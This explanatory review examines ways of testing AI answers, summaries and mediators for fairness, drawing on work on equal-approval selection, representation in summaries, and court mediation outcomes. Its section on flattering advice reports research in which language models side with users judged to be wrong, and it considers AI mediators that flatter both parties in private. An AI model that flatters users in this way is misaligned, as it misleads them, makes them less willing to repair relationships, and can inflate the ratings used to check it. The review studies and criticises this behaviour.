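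"This AI response is fair" can also mean "fair to me", and none of the seven statements was about the other side. Researchers could add a statement such as "This answer is fair to people who disagree with me" and compare the replies with what those people said themselves. If gun-control supporters say an answer is fair to opponents, but most opponents say it leaves out their view, the supporters are wrong at least about its fairness to opponents.

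### Choosing the answer that both sides approve of equally

Stray and colleagues compare the two sides' ratings using a rule called maximum equal approval, which does not rely on any one rater being impartial. They first discard any answer if another has more approval from one side and no less from the other. Economists call the remaining set the Pareto frontier. They then choose the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

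Suppose supporters and opponents of a carbon tax rate three answers. Answer A argues for the tax, B gives the best case for each side, and C says only that the question is complicated.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

C has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer B, so the rule discards C. A and B both stay because switching from either one to the other would lower one side's approval. B wins because its gap is smaller than A's. A rule based only on the average would have chosen A, and a rule based only on the gap would have chosen C.

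Stray and colleagues expect the full frontier to be nearly continuous, because an answer can be slightly reworded in endless ways. Only one point on such a frontier has equal approval, since moving along it always raises one side's approval and lowers the other's. With just eight answers to choose from, there may be no such point, and the answer with the smallest gap can be an odd choice. Suppose the frontier has two answers, one scoring 0.90 and 0.60 and the other 0.50 and 0.61. The rule picks the second, which lowers one side's approval by 0.40 and raises the other's by 0.01 compared with the first. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores would pick the first. Stray and colleagues also tried that rule, and the balanced answer won on the same share of issues.

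| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues won under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 of 20 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

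Giving both sides equal space did not guarantee this result, since one side could have distrusted AI more or thought the arguments presented for its position were poorly chosen. Grok's default answers resemble answer C in the example. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer got more approval from one side and at least as much from the other.

The balanced answer also has the highest simple average, but the rule is still needed because the people who rate a product may come mostly from one side. If nine tenths of the raters were liberals, the liberal argument would average 0.72 and the balanced answer 0.69. Training a model on those averages would push it towards the liberal argument. Maximum equal approval prevents this by giving each side the same weight, whatever its size.

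Balance lowered each side's approval by about 8 per cent on average, but by far more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 per cent on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side.

Only about 4 per cent of people who read a balanced answer strongly disliked it. Of those, 45 per cent complained that it was one-sided, although the answers always gave both sides paragraphs of the same length. Some may have been right, since one side's paragraph can contain weaker arguments even when the lengths match. But the complaint also fits the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

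An earlier version of the rule, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), avoids penalising a text for including the other side. It proposes an answer that as many people as possible on each side would say "fairly includes their perspective". A voter can agree to that and still dislike the text because of what else it includes. The PARETO results rely mainly on plain approval, which mixes a voter's view of how fairly their side is included with their view of the rest of the text, although the choice of statement made little difference to which answers did best.

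### One case file and two ideas of what is fair

People tend to see what benefits them as fair. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on this self-serving bias, along with a field study of negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, and concludes that the bias is an important cause of failed negotiations.

In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Messick and Sentis told people that one worker had earned $25 for seven hours and asked what another should get for ten. People who imagined being the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined being the seven-hour worker said $30.29. Pay in proportion to hours would be $35.71 and equal pay would be $25, so the first group came close to proportional pay and the second was about halfway between the two rules. Both rules are reasonable, but each group gave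 more weight than the other to the one that suited it.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, studied how such differences affect negotiation. They gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff, suing for $100,000, and the other to be the defendant. Before bargaining, each student said what a fair settlement would be and guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded. The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied.

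The main comparison uses the guesses, which are useful because they have a correct answer ($30,560) and the students earned a reward for coming close to it. Without any special instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The difference had averaged $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled, compared with $41,800 in the ten that did not.

To test whether the bias caused failures, Babcock and colleagues had a random half of the pairs list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average difference fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. In earlier experiments, just telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected it to affect their opponent but not themselves.

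An evaluator could use this exercise by asking people to write down the best argument against their own position before they rate a text. If this lowered their fairness ratings for arguments on their own side and raised them for balanced texts, the original ratings probably reflected a failure to think about the other side. Maximum equal approval instead leaves each person's bias in place and balances one side's bias against the other's.

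### Flattering advice and the person who isn't in the room

Opposed biases can cancel only if both sides give a rating. When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, the chatbot's company usually hears from only one of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the AI takes that person's side in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. "Sycophantic" here means agreeing with or flattering users too much.

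They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less, but the value of ratings depends more on how people respond to flattery.

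In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

| Effect of flattering advice (points on a 1–7 scale) | Rated quality of the advice | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
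|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering advice 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, but it made them 10 to 28 per cent less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In an imagined dispute, 50 per cent of those who had read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 75 per cent of those who had read critical advice.

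They also often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues report that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the AI had flattered or criticised them. Yet in the live chats, the flattering AI suggested considering the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its messages, much less often than the critical AI did. So a comment calling the AI "fair" is weak evidence that it had considered both people.

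The experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show how much of the effect came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery misled people, because forum users had judged the person in question to be wrong, though their verdict is only an opinion.

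These results weaken one argument for using approval to test neutrality. Stray and colleagues count it as a success that people who approved of an answer also tended to trust the AI and to say they would use it again. Approval is a sensible measure for their aim, which is a source of information that both sides trust. But flattery also raised trust, by 6 to 9 per cent in two of the experiments, and the stated likelihood of using the AI again by 13 per cent. A developer can't tell from high trust and repeat use whether the AI was even-handed or just agreeable.

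### Errors that both sides share

In a simple model, maximum equal approval can correct for people favouring their own side, but not for errors that raise both sides' ratings. Let x be how far a text leans, from −1 if it argues only for the second side to 1 if it argues only for the first. The first side's approval is q + e + bx and the second side's is q + e − bx. Here q is the real quality of the text, b is how strongly people favour their own side, and e is anything that raises both sides' ratings without making the text better. The two approvals differ by 2b|x|, which is zero only when x is zero. The rule therefore picks an even-handed text however biased the raters are, as long as their biases are opposite and equally strong. But e doesn't affect this gap, and the rule also selects for higher approval from both sides, so it favours texts with a larger e.

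Suppose an AI mediator wrongly tells a landlord and a tenant that going to court would cost them $5,000 each. Both may be relieved to settle and call the terms fair. Neither has a reason to dispute the figure, so it raises both ratings and the gap between them stays small.

Stray and colleagues expect the rule to discourage falsehoods, because each side will object to misleading arguments for the other. They cite recent evidence that political motives help crowdsourced fact-checking. Their expectation is plausible when an error favours one side and someone on the other side can recognise it. The court-costs error favours neither side, so someone has to check the facts separately. Stray and colleagues accept that approval is not the same as truth, and they leave testing whether their rule promotes accuracy to later research.

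Flattery can raise both ratings in the same way. A text that both sides read offers some protection, because the mediator can't tell the landlord that the tenant was unreasonable without the tenant seeing it. But many mediators talk to each party privately first, as in the roommate study. If an AI mediator flatters both parties in those conversations, both may rate it highly and become less willing to compromise. An evaluator would have to read the private conversations to detect this, because the ratings would be high and equal.

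The rule also assumes that both sides use the rating scale in the same way. If the first side marks every AI text down by 0.04 and b is 0.2, the two sides' approval is equal at x = 0.1, a tenth of the way towards the first side's own argument. An organised group could exploit this by agreeing to give low ratings. The balanced answers in PARETO got almost the same average approval from both sides, so there is no sign that this distorted the results. However, the participants knew of no reward for giving low ratings.

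### People who do not get to rate the answer

Some of the people with most at stake in the PARETO issues had little or no say in the ratings. One question was whether to relax child labour laws so that teenagers could work longer hours, but the participants' average age was 40. Another was about the mass deportation of immigrants living in the country illegally. On either issue, both sides could give an answer equally high approval even if it ignored what the policy would do to the people it affects.

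Stray and colleagues recognise that it is hard to decide who counts as a side. One method they suggest selects a fixed number of positions to represent a population, and guarantees a place to any group that is large and like-minded enough. With 1,000 people and four positions, the group needs at least 250 members. A smaller group has no such guarantee, however much the issue matters to its members. Trans athletes, for example, are far too few to qualify in a debate about which teams they may join.

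The paper also discusses the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality between them. It replies that less powerful groups are often the smaller side, and equal approval gives a small side as much influence as a large one. It also argues that people often disagree about which side has more power, so a rule that tried to correct for power would start a new dispute. These are good reasons for treating the recognised sides equally, but doing so doesn't help people who belong to neither.

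The same gap can appear in an ordinary settlement. Suppose a landlord lets a tenant run a noisy workshop in return for a higher rent. Both rate the deal six out of seven, but the neighbour downstairs, who will hear the noise every evening, has not rated it. An evaluator could ask her what she thinks of the deal, or ask someone with no stake in it to read the terms with her in mind.

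## Outside judges: checking whether AI summaries represent everyone

Someone with no stake in the workshop deal should be less prone to the self-serving judgements that people make about their own disputes. An outside judge, whether a person or an AI model, is more useful when the group is larger. When an AI system condenses hundreds of comments from a public consultation, each contributor can easily check whether the summary includes her own point, but an outsider can compare it with all of the comments.

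Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) carried out a large audit of this kind in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They had 300 Americans answer each of ten questions on topics such as tariffs, tipping and refugees, collecting 3,000 written opinions. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from batches of these opinions. Six new people then judged each summary, making 4,500 judges in all. Each judge wrote down their own view before reading the summary, then rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected that view, how informative it was, how balanced it was, and how strongly they would approve of policymakers using it.

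These raters were only partly outsiders. They had not contributed to the discussion, but they had their own opinions about tariffs and refugees. If a rater's view was missing from a summary, the model might have left it out, or nobody in that batch might have expressed it.

### Training a model to judge like a person

Zhu and colleagues wanted to compare 18 models on summaries of up to 300 opinions each. This would have required far too many human ratings, so they trained a small language model to predict the ratings. Given the question, one person's opinion and the summary, it produces four scores between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of human ratings and tested it on the other 900. With this automated judge, they could score a summary from each contributor's standpoint.

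The table gives the rank correlation between automated and human ratings, where 1 would mean that the two ordered everything identically.

| Automated judge | Reflects my view | Informative | Balanced | Fit for policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, original ten topics | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 shown five examples, original topics | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Trained judge, two new topics | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

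The trained judge did better than GPT-5, though newer models may do better than both. But the trained judge did much worse on the two new topics, phones in schools and flexible working, so an organiser who used it for a consultation on a new subject would learn little from its scores.

It is hard to say how good 0.47 is, because Zhu and colleagues do not report how closely their human raters agreed. If two people with the same opinion give quite different ratings to the same summary, no judge could predict both ratings well. The researchers also compared how the judge and people ranked the five summarising models. For how well summaries reflected people's views, the rank correlation was 0.60. With only five models, a random ranking would do at least that well 17.5 per cent of the time.

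### Lower scores for minority views

To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked each writer whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. For every model tested, the automated judge scored summaries lower on how well they reflected the views of people who answered yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, or about 0.64 and 0.16 of a point on the original five-point scale.

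The tariff gap is large compared with the differences between models. The best of the 18 models averaged 0.62 across all four ratings, and the worst averaged 0.55. An organiser who chose a model by its average score could therefore gain less than some minority contributors lose whichever model is used.

Random errors in the automated judge's individual predictions matter less here because they mostly cancel out over a thousand opinions. But if its training data included few unusual opinions, the judge might be systematically worse at recognising them in a summary, and that error would not cancel out.

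A lower score also doesn't prove that a summary is unfair. Suppose a summary gives four sentences to the 80 per cent who think tariffs will do harm and one to the 20 per cent who disagree. Someone in the smaller group may say that it reflects her view poorly, even though her side got its share of the space. The survey question did not specify how much space a minority should get. Zhu and colleagues also relied on people's own beliefs about whether they were in a minority, and those beliefs can be wrong. An evaluator could supplement the scores by listing the arguments minority contributors made and checking which appear in the summary.

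Zhu and colleagues also warn that the order in which a model reads the opinions may bias its summary. An organiser could check for this by shuffling the comments and having the model write the summary again. Scores improved as the number of opinions increased to about 100, and then levelled off.

### What an outsider can miss

An outside judge reads what people wrote, which may not show how much they care. Suppose 95 residents would slightly prefer a faster bus with fewer stops, and five cannot walk to the next stop. If those five write only "please keep the stop", the judge may think half a sentence in the summary is enough to represent them. The five could explain how much they need the stop, but people who care less could exaggerate their own needs.

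A large consultation also has too many comments for a human judge to read. Tessler and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that checking a statement based on 1,000 opinions is already hard, even for basic errors such as opinions the AI invented. They suggest, as one option, dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, writing a statement for each group, and then combining the statements ten at a time, so that people could inspect the result at every level. But if a minority of 100 people were spread across the groups, one in each, they could be outnumbered nine to one everywhere, and their view might never reach the second level.

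AI judges can read everything, but they have biases too. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that a text's length, its position in a comparison and its appeals to authority can influence them. They also cite a study in which subject experts agreed with AI judges only about two thirds of the time on complex material. Length may also bias people, and Zhu and colleagues saw possible signs of this in their human ratings. An evaluator can test for length bias by padding a summary with empty sentences and checking whether its score rises.

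An AI judge might also favour text in its own style, especially when the same model writes the summary and rates it. Having a second model judge the summary is a useful check, but it may show only that the two models disagree, as the AI judges did in the Habermolt tests.

Outsiders can also disagree with participants. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements, but outside judges did not find them significantly fairer. Both groups could have been right, because a participant may prefer a statement for its clarity rather than its fairness.

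### Popular but vague

Outsiders agree more closely when the question is narrow. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a website where people practise writing policies that those who disagree might accept. They scored each policy with a rubric that deliberately ignores how popular it is. Validity (V) is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for nonsense. Specificity (S) runs from 0 to 3, justification (J) from 0 to 2, and acknowledgement of other perspectives (P) is 0 or 1. The quality score is

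Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3.

| Statement | S | J | P | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage should be fair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An $18 minimum wage, funded by a tax on the richest 1 per cent, with payments to help small businesses | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A $30 minimum wage now and $35 next year, with fines for employers who pay less, because workers can't afford their rent | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |

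Two human coders and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the rubric to 12 statements. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.82 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreeing on whether a policy contains a number is much easier than agreeing on how well it reflects someone's view. Agreement would probably also be lower on new statements, because the coders had used these 12 to refine the instructions.

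The rubric can identify an empty statement, but it is a poor test of fairness. The third policy does not address employers' concerns, yet it scores as high as the second, which helps small businesses. A statement also gets the full mark for perspectives if it mentions one competing concern, even if it leaves out five others.

In the experiment, 44 students tried to write policies with as much support as possible. GPT-4.1 predicted that support from interviews with 90 Americans. Some students could listen to the interviewees explain their views, while the others saw only how the predicted support was spread. Both groups reached about 70 to 75 per cent predicted support. The average quality score was 0.46 for students who could hear the reasons and 0.35 for those who could not, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The clearest difference was in acknowledging other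 perspectives, with averages of 0.59 and 0.31 respectively.

One student without access to the interviews described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Another, who did have access, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Their comments fit Tessler and colleagues' warning about bland statements. But nobody asked the interviewees about the students' drafts. Ravi and colleagues had checked GPT-4.1's predictions only against positions the interviewees had already stated, and 82 per cent were correct. The students may have learned what works on GPT-4.1, which could accept vague wording more readily than people do.

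Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, give a more general reason to score quality separately. They argue that satisfaction can conflict with good deliberation because users may prefer simplification to nuance and agreement to productive disagreement.

Vague wording can also help people settle a dispute. Suppose the landlord and the tenant agree that the workshop may operate "at reasonable hours". The landlord takes this to mean until six in the evening, and the tenant until ten. Both may rate the clause highly because each has read it in their own favour. An outside judge could ask each of them separately whether the tenant may run a saw at eight. If they give different answers without realising it, they have rated two different deals. Sometimes, though, the parties know that a clause is vague and prefer to deal with the problem if it comes up, which is reasonable.

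### Seventy people, thirty people and ten statements

Generative social choice combines voting theory with language models that can write new options. Researchers in the field use a mathematical test of representation instead of a judge's impression. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) apply this test to sets of statements meant to portray a group's range of opinions, so the statements may contradict one another.

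Suppose 70 people hold view X, 30 hold view Y, and a system must choose ten statements. Each person approves of every statement of their own view and of no others. Ten X statements have an average approval of 70 per cent. Seven X and three Y statements average (7 × 70 + 3 × 30) / 10, or 58 per cent. A developer who picked the set with the higher average approval would leave the 30 people who hold view Y without a single statement they approve of.

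Fish and colleagues propose a test called balanced justified representation. With 100 people and ten statements, each statement should represent ten people, so we match each person to one statement, with ten people per statement. The matching fails if, for some rating level, ten or more people would all rate another statement at or above that level but all rate their matched statements below it. The other statement can be one that nobody has written yet. A set of statements passes if at least one matching does not fail.

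| Set | Average approval | People matched to a statement they approve of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 X, 0 Y | 70% | 70 | Fails |
| 8 X, 2 Y | 62% | 90 | Fails |
| 7 X, 3 Y | 58% | 100 | Passes |

The second set fails because its two Y statements represent only 20 of the 30 people who hold view Y. The other ten are just enough to qualify for a statement of their own. A set of six X and four Y statements would also fail, because it would leave ten people who hold view X unrepresented.

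The equal matching is important because a weaker version of the test only requires each person to approve of something in the set, so one X statement and nine Y statements would pass. In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with almost the same title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give the example of nine people with one opinion and one person with the opposite opinion. A set that gave both opinions equal space would pass the weaker test, but they say it could be highly misleading.

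Fish and colleagues also describe a way to build a set that passes. The system looks for a statement and a group of ten people whose lowest rating of that statement is as high as possible. It adds the statement to the set, removes those ten people and repeats the search with the remaining 90. In the example, this produces seven X statements and three Y statements.

The researchers tried a version of this method on the topic of abortion in August 2024. The model GPT-4o read the views of 100 Americans and helped to write five statements, which another 100 people rated from 0 to 6. The researchers then matched 20 of these raters to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

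The average rating was 5.31 for a matched statement but only 2.74 across all ten statements in the survey, five of which came from a simpler method. A set of statements about abortion should get a low overall average if it represents people who disagree. An evaluator who looked only at the overall average would have thought the statements poor.

The simpler method also did well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked it for five statements, 78 of the 100 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented. The more elaborate method made only a modest difference in this trial.

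### What the guarantee assumes

The proof by Fish and colleagues assumes that the AI can perfectly predict how anyone would rate any statement and can find the best of all possible statements for a group. Real models only approximate this. In the abortion survey, GPT-4o predicted a person's rating of one statement from their written answers and their ratings of four other statements. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. So an AI outsider can predict people's ratings fairly well if it knows a lot about them, but few consultations would give it that much information.

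Boehmer and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for such errors but weakens as they grow. For example, if errors double how large a neglected group must be before the test counts it, the set of eight X and two Y statements passes, although it leaves out ten people. The guarantee depends on the largest prediction error, while experiments usually report the average. A model that is off by less than a point on average may still be badly wrong about a few people, and those with unusual views are the most likely to be among them.

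The test also depends on what people are rating. Suppose all 100 people approve of the statement "the government should listen to everyone". If they can only approve or disapprove, ten versions of that sentence pass the test with 100 per cent approval. Graded ratings can prevent this. If people who hold view X give the vague sentence a 3 and a clear X statement a 6, any ten of them have grounds to object. Fish and colleagues therefore define a rating as how accurately and completely a statement captures a person's view. They warn that a looser definition, under which several statements could each cover part of someone's view, would lead to sets of vague, inoffensive statements.

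Even with perfect predictions, the test is a weak check on a single compromise. If there is only one statement, it represents everyone, so only the whole group is large enough to object. The statement fails only if everyone would rate some other statement higher than anyone rates this one. The statement rated 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 in the earlier example would pass, because nobody can rate anything above 7. Proportional representation requires several places to divide among a group, and a settlement between a landlord and a tenant has only one.

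For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest having participants write statements and vote on them alongside the AI's set. The organisers would reject the set if one of the participants' statements revealed a large enough neglected group. This would replace the AI's predictions with real votes, though there could still be a better statement that nobody had thought of. It would also be easier for participants than rating fairness, since each person only has to judge how well a statement captures her own view.

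## Court mediation followed over time: do ratings predict what happens later?

An outsider can compare a settlement with what each side wanted, but can't tell whether the parties will still stand by it in six months. Researchers have followed people after court mediation since the late 1970s, and their data can be used to test whether fairness ratings predict what happens later. There is surprisingly little evidence that people who call a deal fair are more likely to keep to it.

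### Who paid in Maine

In *Mediation in Small Claims Court* (1984), McEwen and Maiman studied 403 contested claims of up to $800 in six Maine courts. A mediator usually met both parties together for 20 to 40 minutes, and the case went to the judge if they could not agree. In 316 cases the defendant ended up owing something, nearly always money. Interviewers asked four to eight weeks later whether the defendant had paid, and checked again 6 to 18 months after the case if the debt was still outstanding.

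| How the case ended | Cases | Paid in full | Paid part | Paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties settled in mediation | 114 | 80.7% | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Parties settled on their own | 29 | 48.3% | 37.9% | 13.8% |
| Judge decided after mediation failed | 36 | 61.1% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| Judge decided without mediation | 137 | 44.5% | 20.4% | 35.0% |

McEwen and Maiman attribute the difference mainly to consent. Someone who accepts a settlement they could have refused has given their word and taken some responsibility for it, whereas a judge's order is imposed on them. In bargaining, each side can also make concessions, which puts pressure on the other to reciprocate. The defendant complied fully in all 14 cases where the plaintiff also took on an obligation.

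The result doesn't seem to come from more cooperative people choosing mediation. Judges sent many cases to mediation without offering a choice, and defendants in those cases paid in full almost as often (78.0 per cent) as those who had chosen it (82.2 per cent).

The terms explain more of the high compliance. Mediated settlements averaged 55 per cent of the claim and judgments 80 per cent, so defendants who settled in mediation had less to pay. More than a third of agreed settlements also required payment on the spot or the same day, compared with 9 per cent of judgments, so some of the high compliance came from people who paid before they had time to change their minds. Before adjustment, defendants who had agreed to a settlement, with or without a mediator, were about 25 percentage points more likely to pay at least part of what they owed than those under a judge's order. After McEwen and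 Maiman allowed for the terms, the amount and the type of defendant, the difference was about 11 points.

The consent explanation fits less well with the 29 cases that the parties settled on their own. Those defendants had also consented, but they paid in full only slightly more often than defendants whom a judge had ordered to pay. They did make partial payments more often, and some of their instalments may not have been due yet.

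### The defendants who thought it unfair and paid anyway

The Maine interviewers also asked defendants whether the outcome was fair.

| | Called it fair | Called it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed settlement: paid in full | 83% | 75% |
| Agreed settlement: paid nothing | 7% | 8% |
| Judge's decision: paid in full | 63% | 46% |
| Judge's decision: paid nothing | 18% | 40% |

Across all cases, defendants who thought the outcome was fair were significantly more likely to pay at least something. The table suggests that this difference came mostly from the cases a judge decided. Among defendants who settled, about 74 called the settlement fair and about 40 called it unfair. With groups of that size, the 8-point gap in full payment could easily be chance. Three quarters of those who called their settlement unfair paid it in full.

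These ratings weren't strictly predictions either, because 73 per cent of the defendants who had settled in mediation had already paid in full by the first interview. Some may have called the deal fair to feel all right about having paid.

People had many reasons for agreeing to terms they later called unfair. One plaintiff told the interviewers, "By then I was worn down; I was tired of it". A defendant had a plane to catch. McEwen and Maiman still count such agreements as consent, because the person could have said no. They suggest measuring that freedom by how often parties reject tentative agreements. About 35 per cent of mediations in the Maine courts ended without a settlement. An evaluator could report the non-settlement rate for an AI mediator too, and could examine more closely any system whose drafts nobody refuses.

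Wissler (1995), in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, found even less of a link between ratings and payment. She interviewed 281 people 6 to 12 weeks after their cases in four Boston-area courts. Defendants paid in full in 62 per cent of mediated cases and 60 per cent of those that had only a trial. Defendants' ratings of how fair the process and outcome were, and how satisfied they were with each, were not significantly related to how much they paid.

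Only about 60 defendants answered these questions, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Satisfaction with the process had a correlation of 0.26 with payment, which would have counted as significant if Wissler had run only that one test. Payment was more strongly correlated with the size of the debt (−0.39) and with feeling obliged to pay (0.37). Feeling obliged is different from believing the terms are fair, since people can feel bound by a promise they regret. But people who had settled felt no more obliged than people under a judge's order, so Wissler's results don't support the idea that consent creates this feeling.

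The Boston findings on payment may be the exception. Wissler (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases*, reviewed ten studies of small-claims mediation. Most of those that compared compliance found it higher after mediation than after trial. Only one of the ten assigned cases to mediation or trial roughly at random.

### Satisfaction at the end of the session

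Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, came closer to a true test of prediction because they questioned people right after the session and again four to eight months later. They recorded 73 community mediation sessions in New York State and coded what happened in them. A companion paper, *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation*, defines short-term success as reaching agreement, achieving one's goals and being satisfied right after the session.

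Neither the parties' immediate satisfaction nor the quality of the agreement, meaning how well it solved the immediate problems, predicted long-term success. Long-term success meant that the parties kept to the agreement, got on better and had no new problems. Grading the text of the agreement would therefore have predicted the later outcome no better than asking the parties whether they were pleased.

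Long-term success was more likely when the parties had worked on the problem together and when they thought the procedure had been fair, and both predicted it better than satisfaction did. Asking about procedural fairness may therefore be more useful than asking about satisfaction for predicting whether a settlement will last. With 73 cases, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant, so satisfaction may have had a weak effect that the study missed.

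The Maryland judiciary collected richer data for the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016). Researchers watched sessions in four places and coded what the mediators did. They surveyed the parties before and after each session, telephoned them three to six months later, and checked the court records after a year. An "enforcement action" means going back to court to make the other side comply, for instance by having money taken from their wages.

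| In the session | Ratings straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The parties reached agreement | More satisfied, outcome seen as fairer | No detectable effect |
| The mediator offered opinions and solutions | No detectable effect | Less satisfied, less likely to say the outcome was working |
| The mediator asked the parties for solutions | Less pressured, more joint control | Fewer enforcement actions |
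| The mediator spent more time with each side alone | Less satisfied, outcome seen as less fair | More enforcement actions |
| The mediator had handled more cases that year | Less likely to feel they had understood each other | Fewer enforcement actions |

These results connect mediators' behaviour with ratings and later events, so they test the ratings only indirectly. The early ratings were consistent with later events in the third and fourth rows, gave no sign of the problem in the second, and suggested the opposite of what happened in the last. The first row matters most to developers who publish satisfaction scores from successful sessions, because the satisfaction of having reached agreement had no measurable effect a few months later.

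These findings are all associations. Mediators may have offered more opinions in disputes that were going badly, although the analysis allowed for how complex and hostile each case was. If the pattern carries over to software, it would apply to AI mediators that draft the terms, because they offer their own solution every time, and to those that question each party privately, because they spend much of the session with each side alone. The effects of private meetings vary, however. In Maryland disputes over access to children, according to Resolution Systems Institute, parents were more likely to feel that the mediator respected them and stayed neutral when the mediator spent more of the session with each of them separately.

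Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter (2017), in *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, compared alternative dispute resolution (ADR), mostly mediation, with going straight to trial. They estimated that a case had a 21 per cent chance of returning to court for enforcement within a year if the parties had settled through ADR, and a 42 per cent chance otherwise. This large difference concerns the effect of settling. It doesn't show whether people who rated their settlement higher were less likely to return to court.

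### Accepting a decision and obeying it

Ratings predict acceptance much better than they predict payment. MacCoun reports a study of non-binding arbitration in federal courts in nine states, where either side could reject the arbitrator's award and ask for a trial. With the size of the award held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived procedural fairness went with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance. The standardised coefficient for the size of the award was 0.20.

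This is good evidence that the ratings measure something that affects behaviour, since rejecting an award has real consequences. It is weaker evidence that the awards are fair, because a rating predicts acceptance just as well when people accept a poor award because they were treated courteously. The size of an award is also a crude guide to its fairness, because $10,000 may be generous for one claim and far too little for another.

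MacCoun also describes a California survey by Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo about people's dealings with legal authorities. Accepting the outcome was related to trust in the authority's motives (coefficient 0.46) and to fair treatment (0.32), but complying was only weakly related to them (0.12 and 0.06). Whether people thought the outcome itself was fair was only weakly related to acceptance (0.09) and compliance (0.07). Tyler and Huo suggest that people may comply because they fear force or punishment, whatever they think of the decision.

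Some studies of obedience to the law have found stronger links. Tyler interviewed people in Chicago twice. Their opinion of the police and courts in the first interview predicted their later compliance better than their earlier compliance predicted their later opinion. This makes it less likely that people were just justifying what they had already done. But these studies measured obedience to the law in general, which is quite different from paying a particular neighbour $300.

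### Why a kept promise can still be a bad bargain

Suppose a landlord claims $600 for damage that would cost $200 to repair. The tenant can't take another day off work for a trial, so he signs a settlement and pays the full $600. The settlement is unfair, even though it lasts and nobody returns to court.

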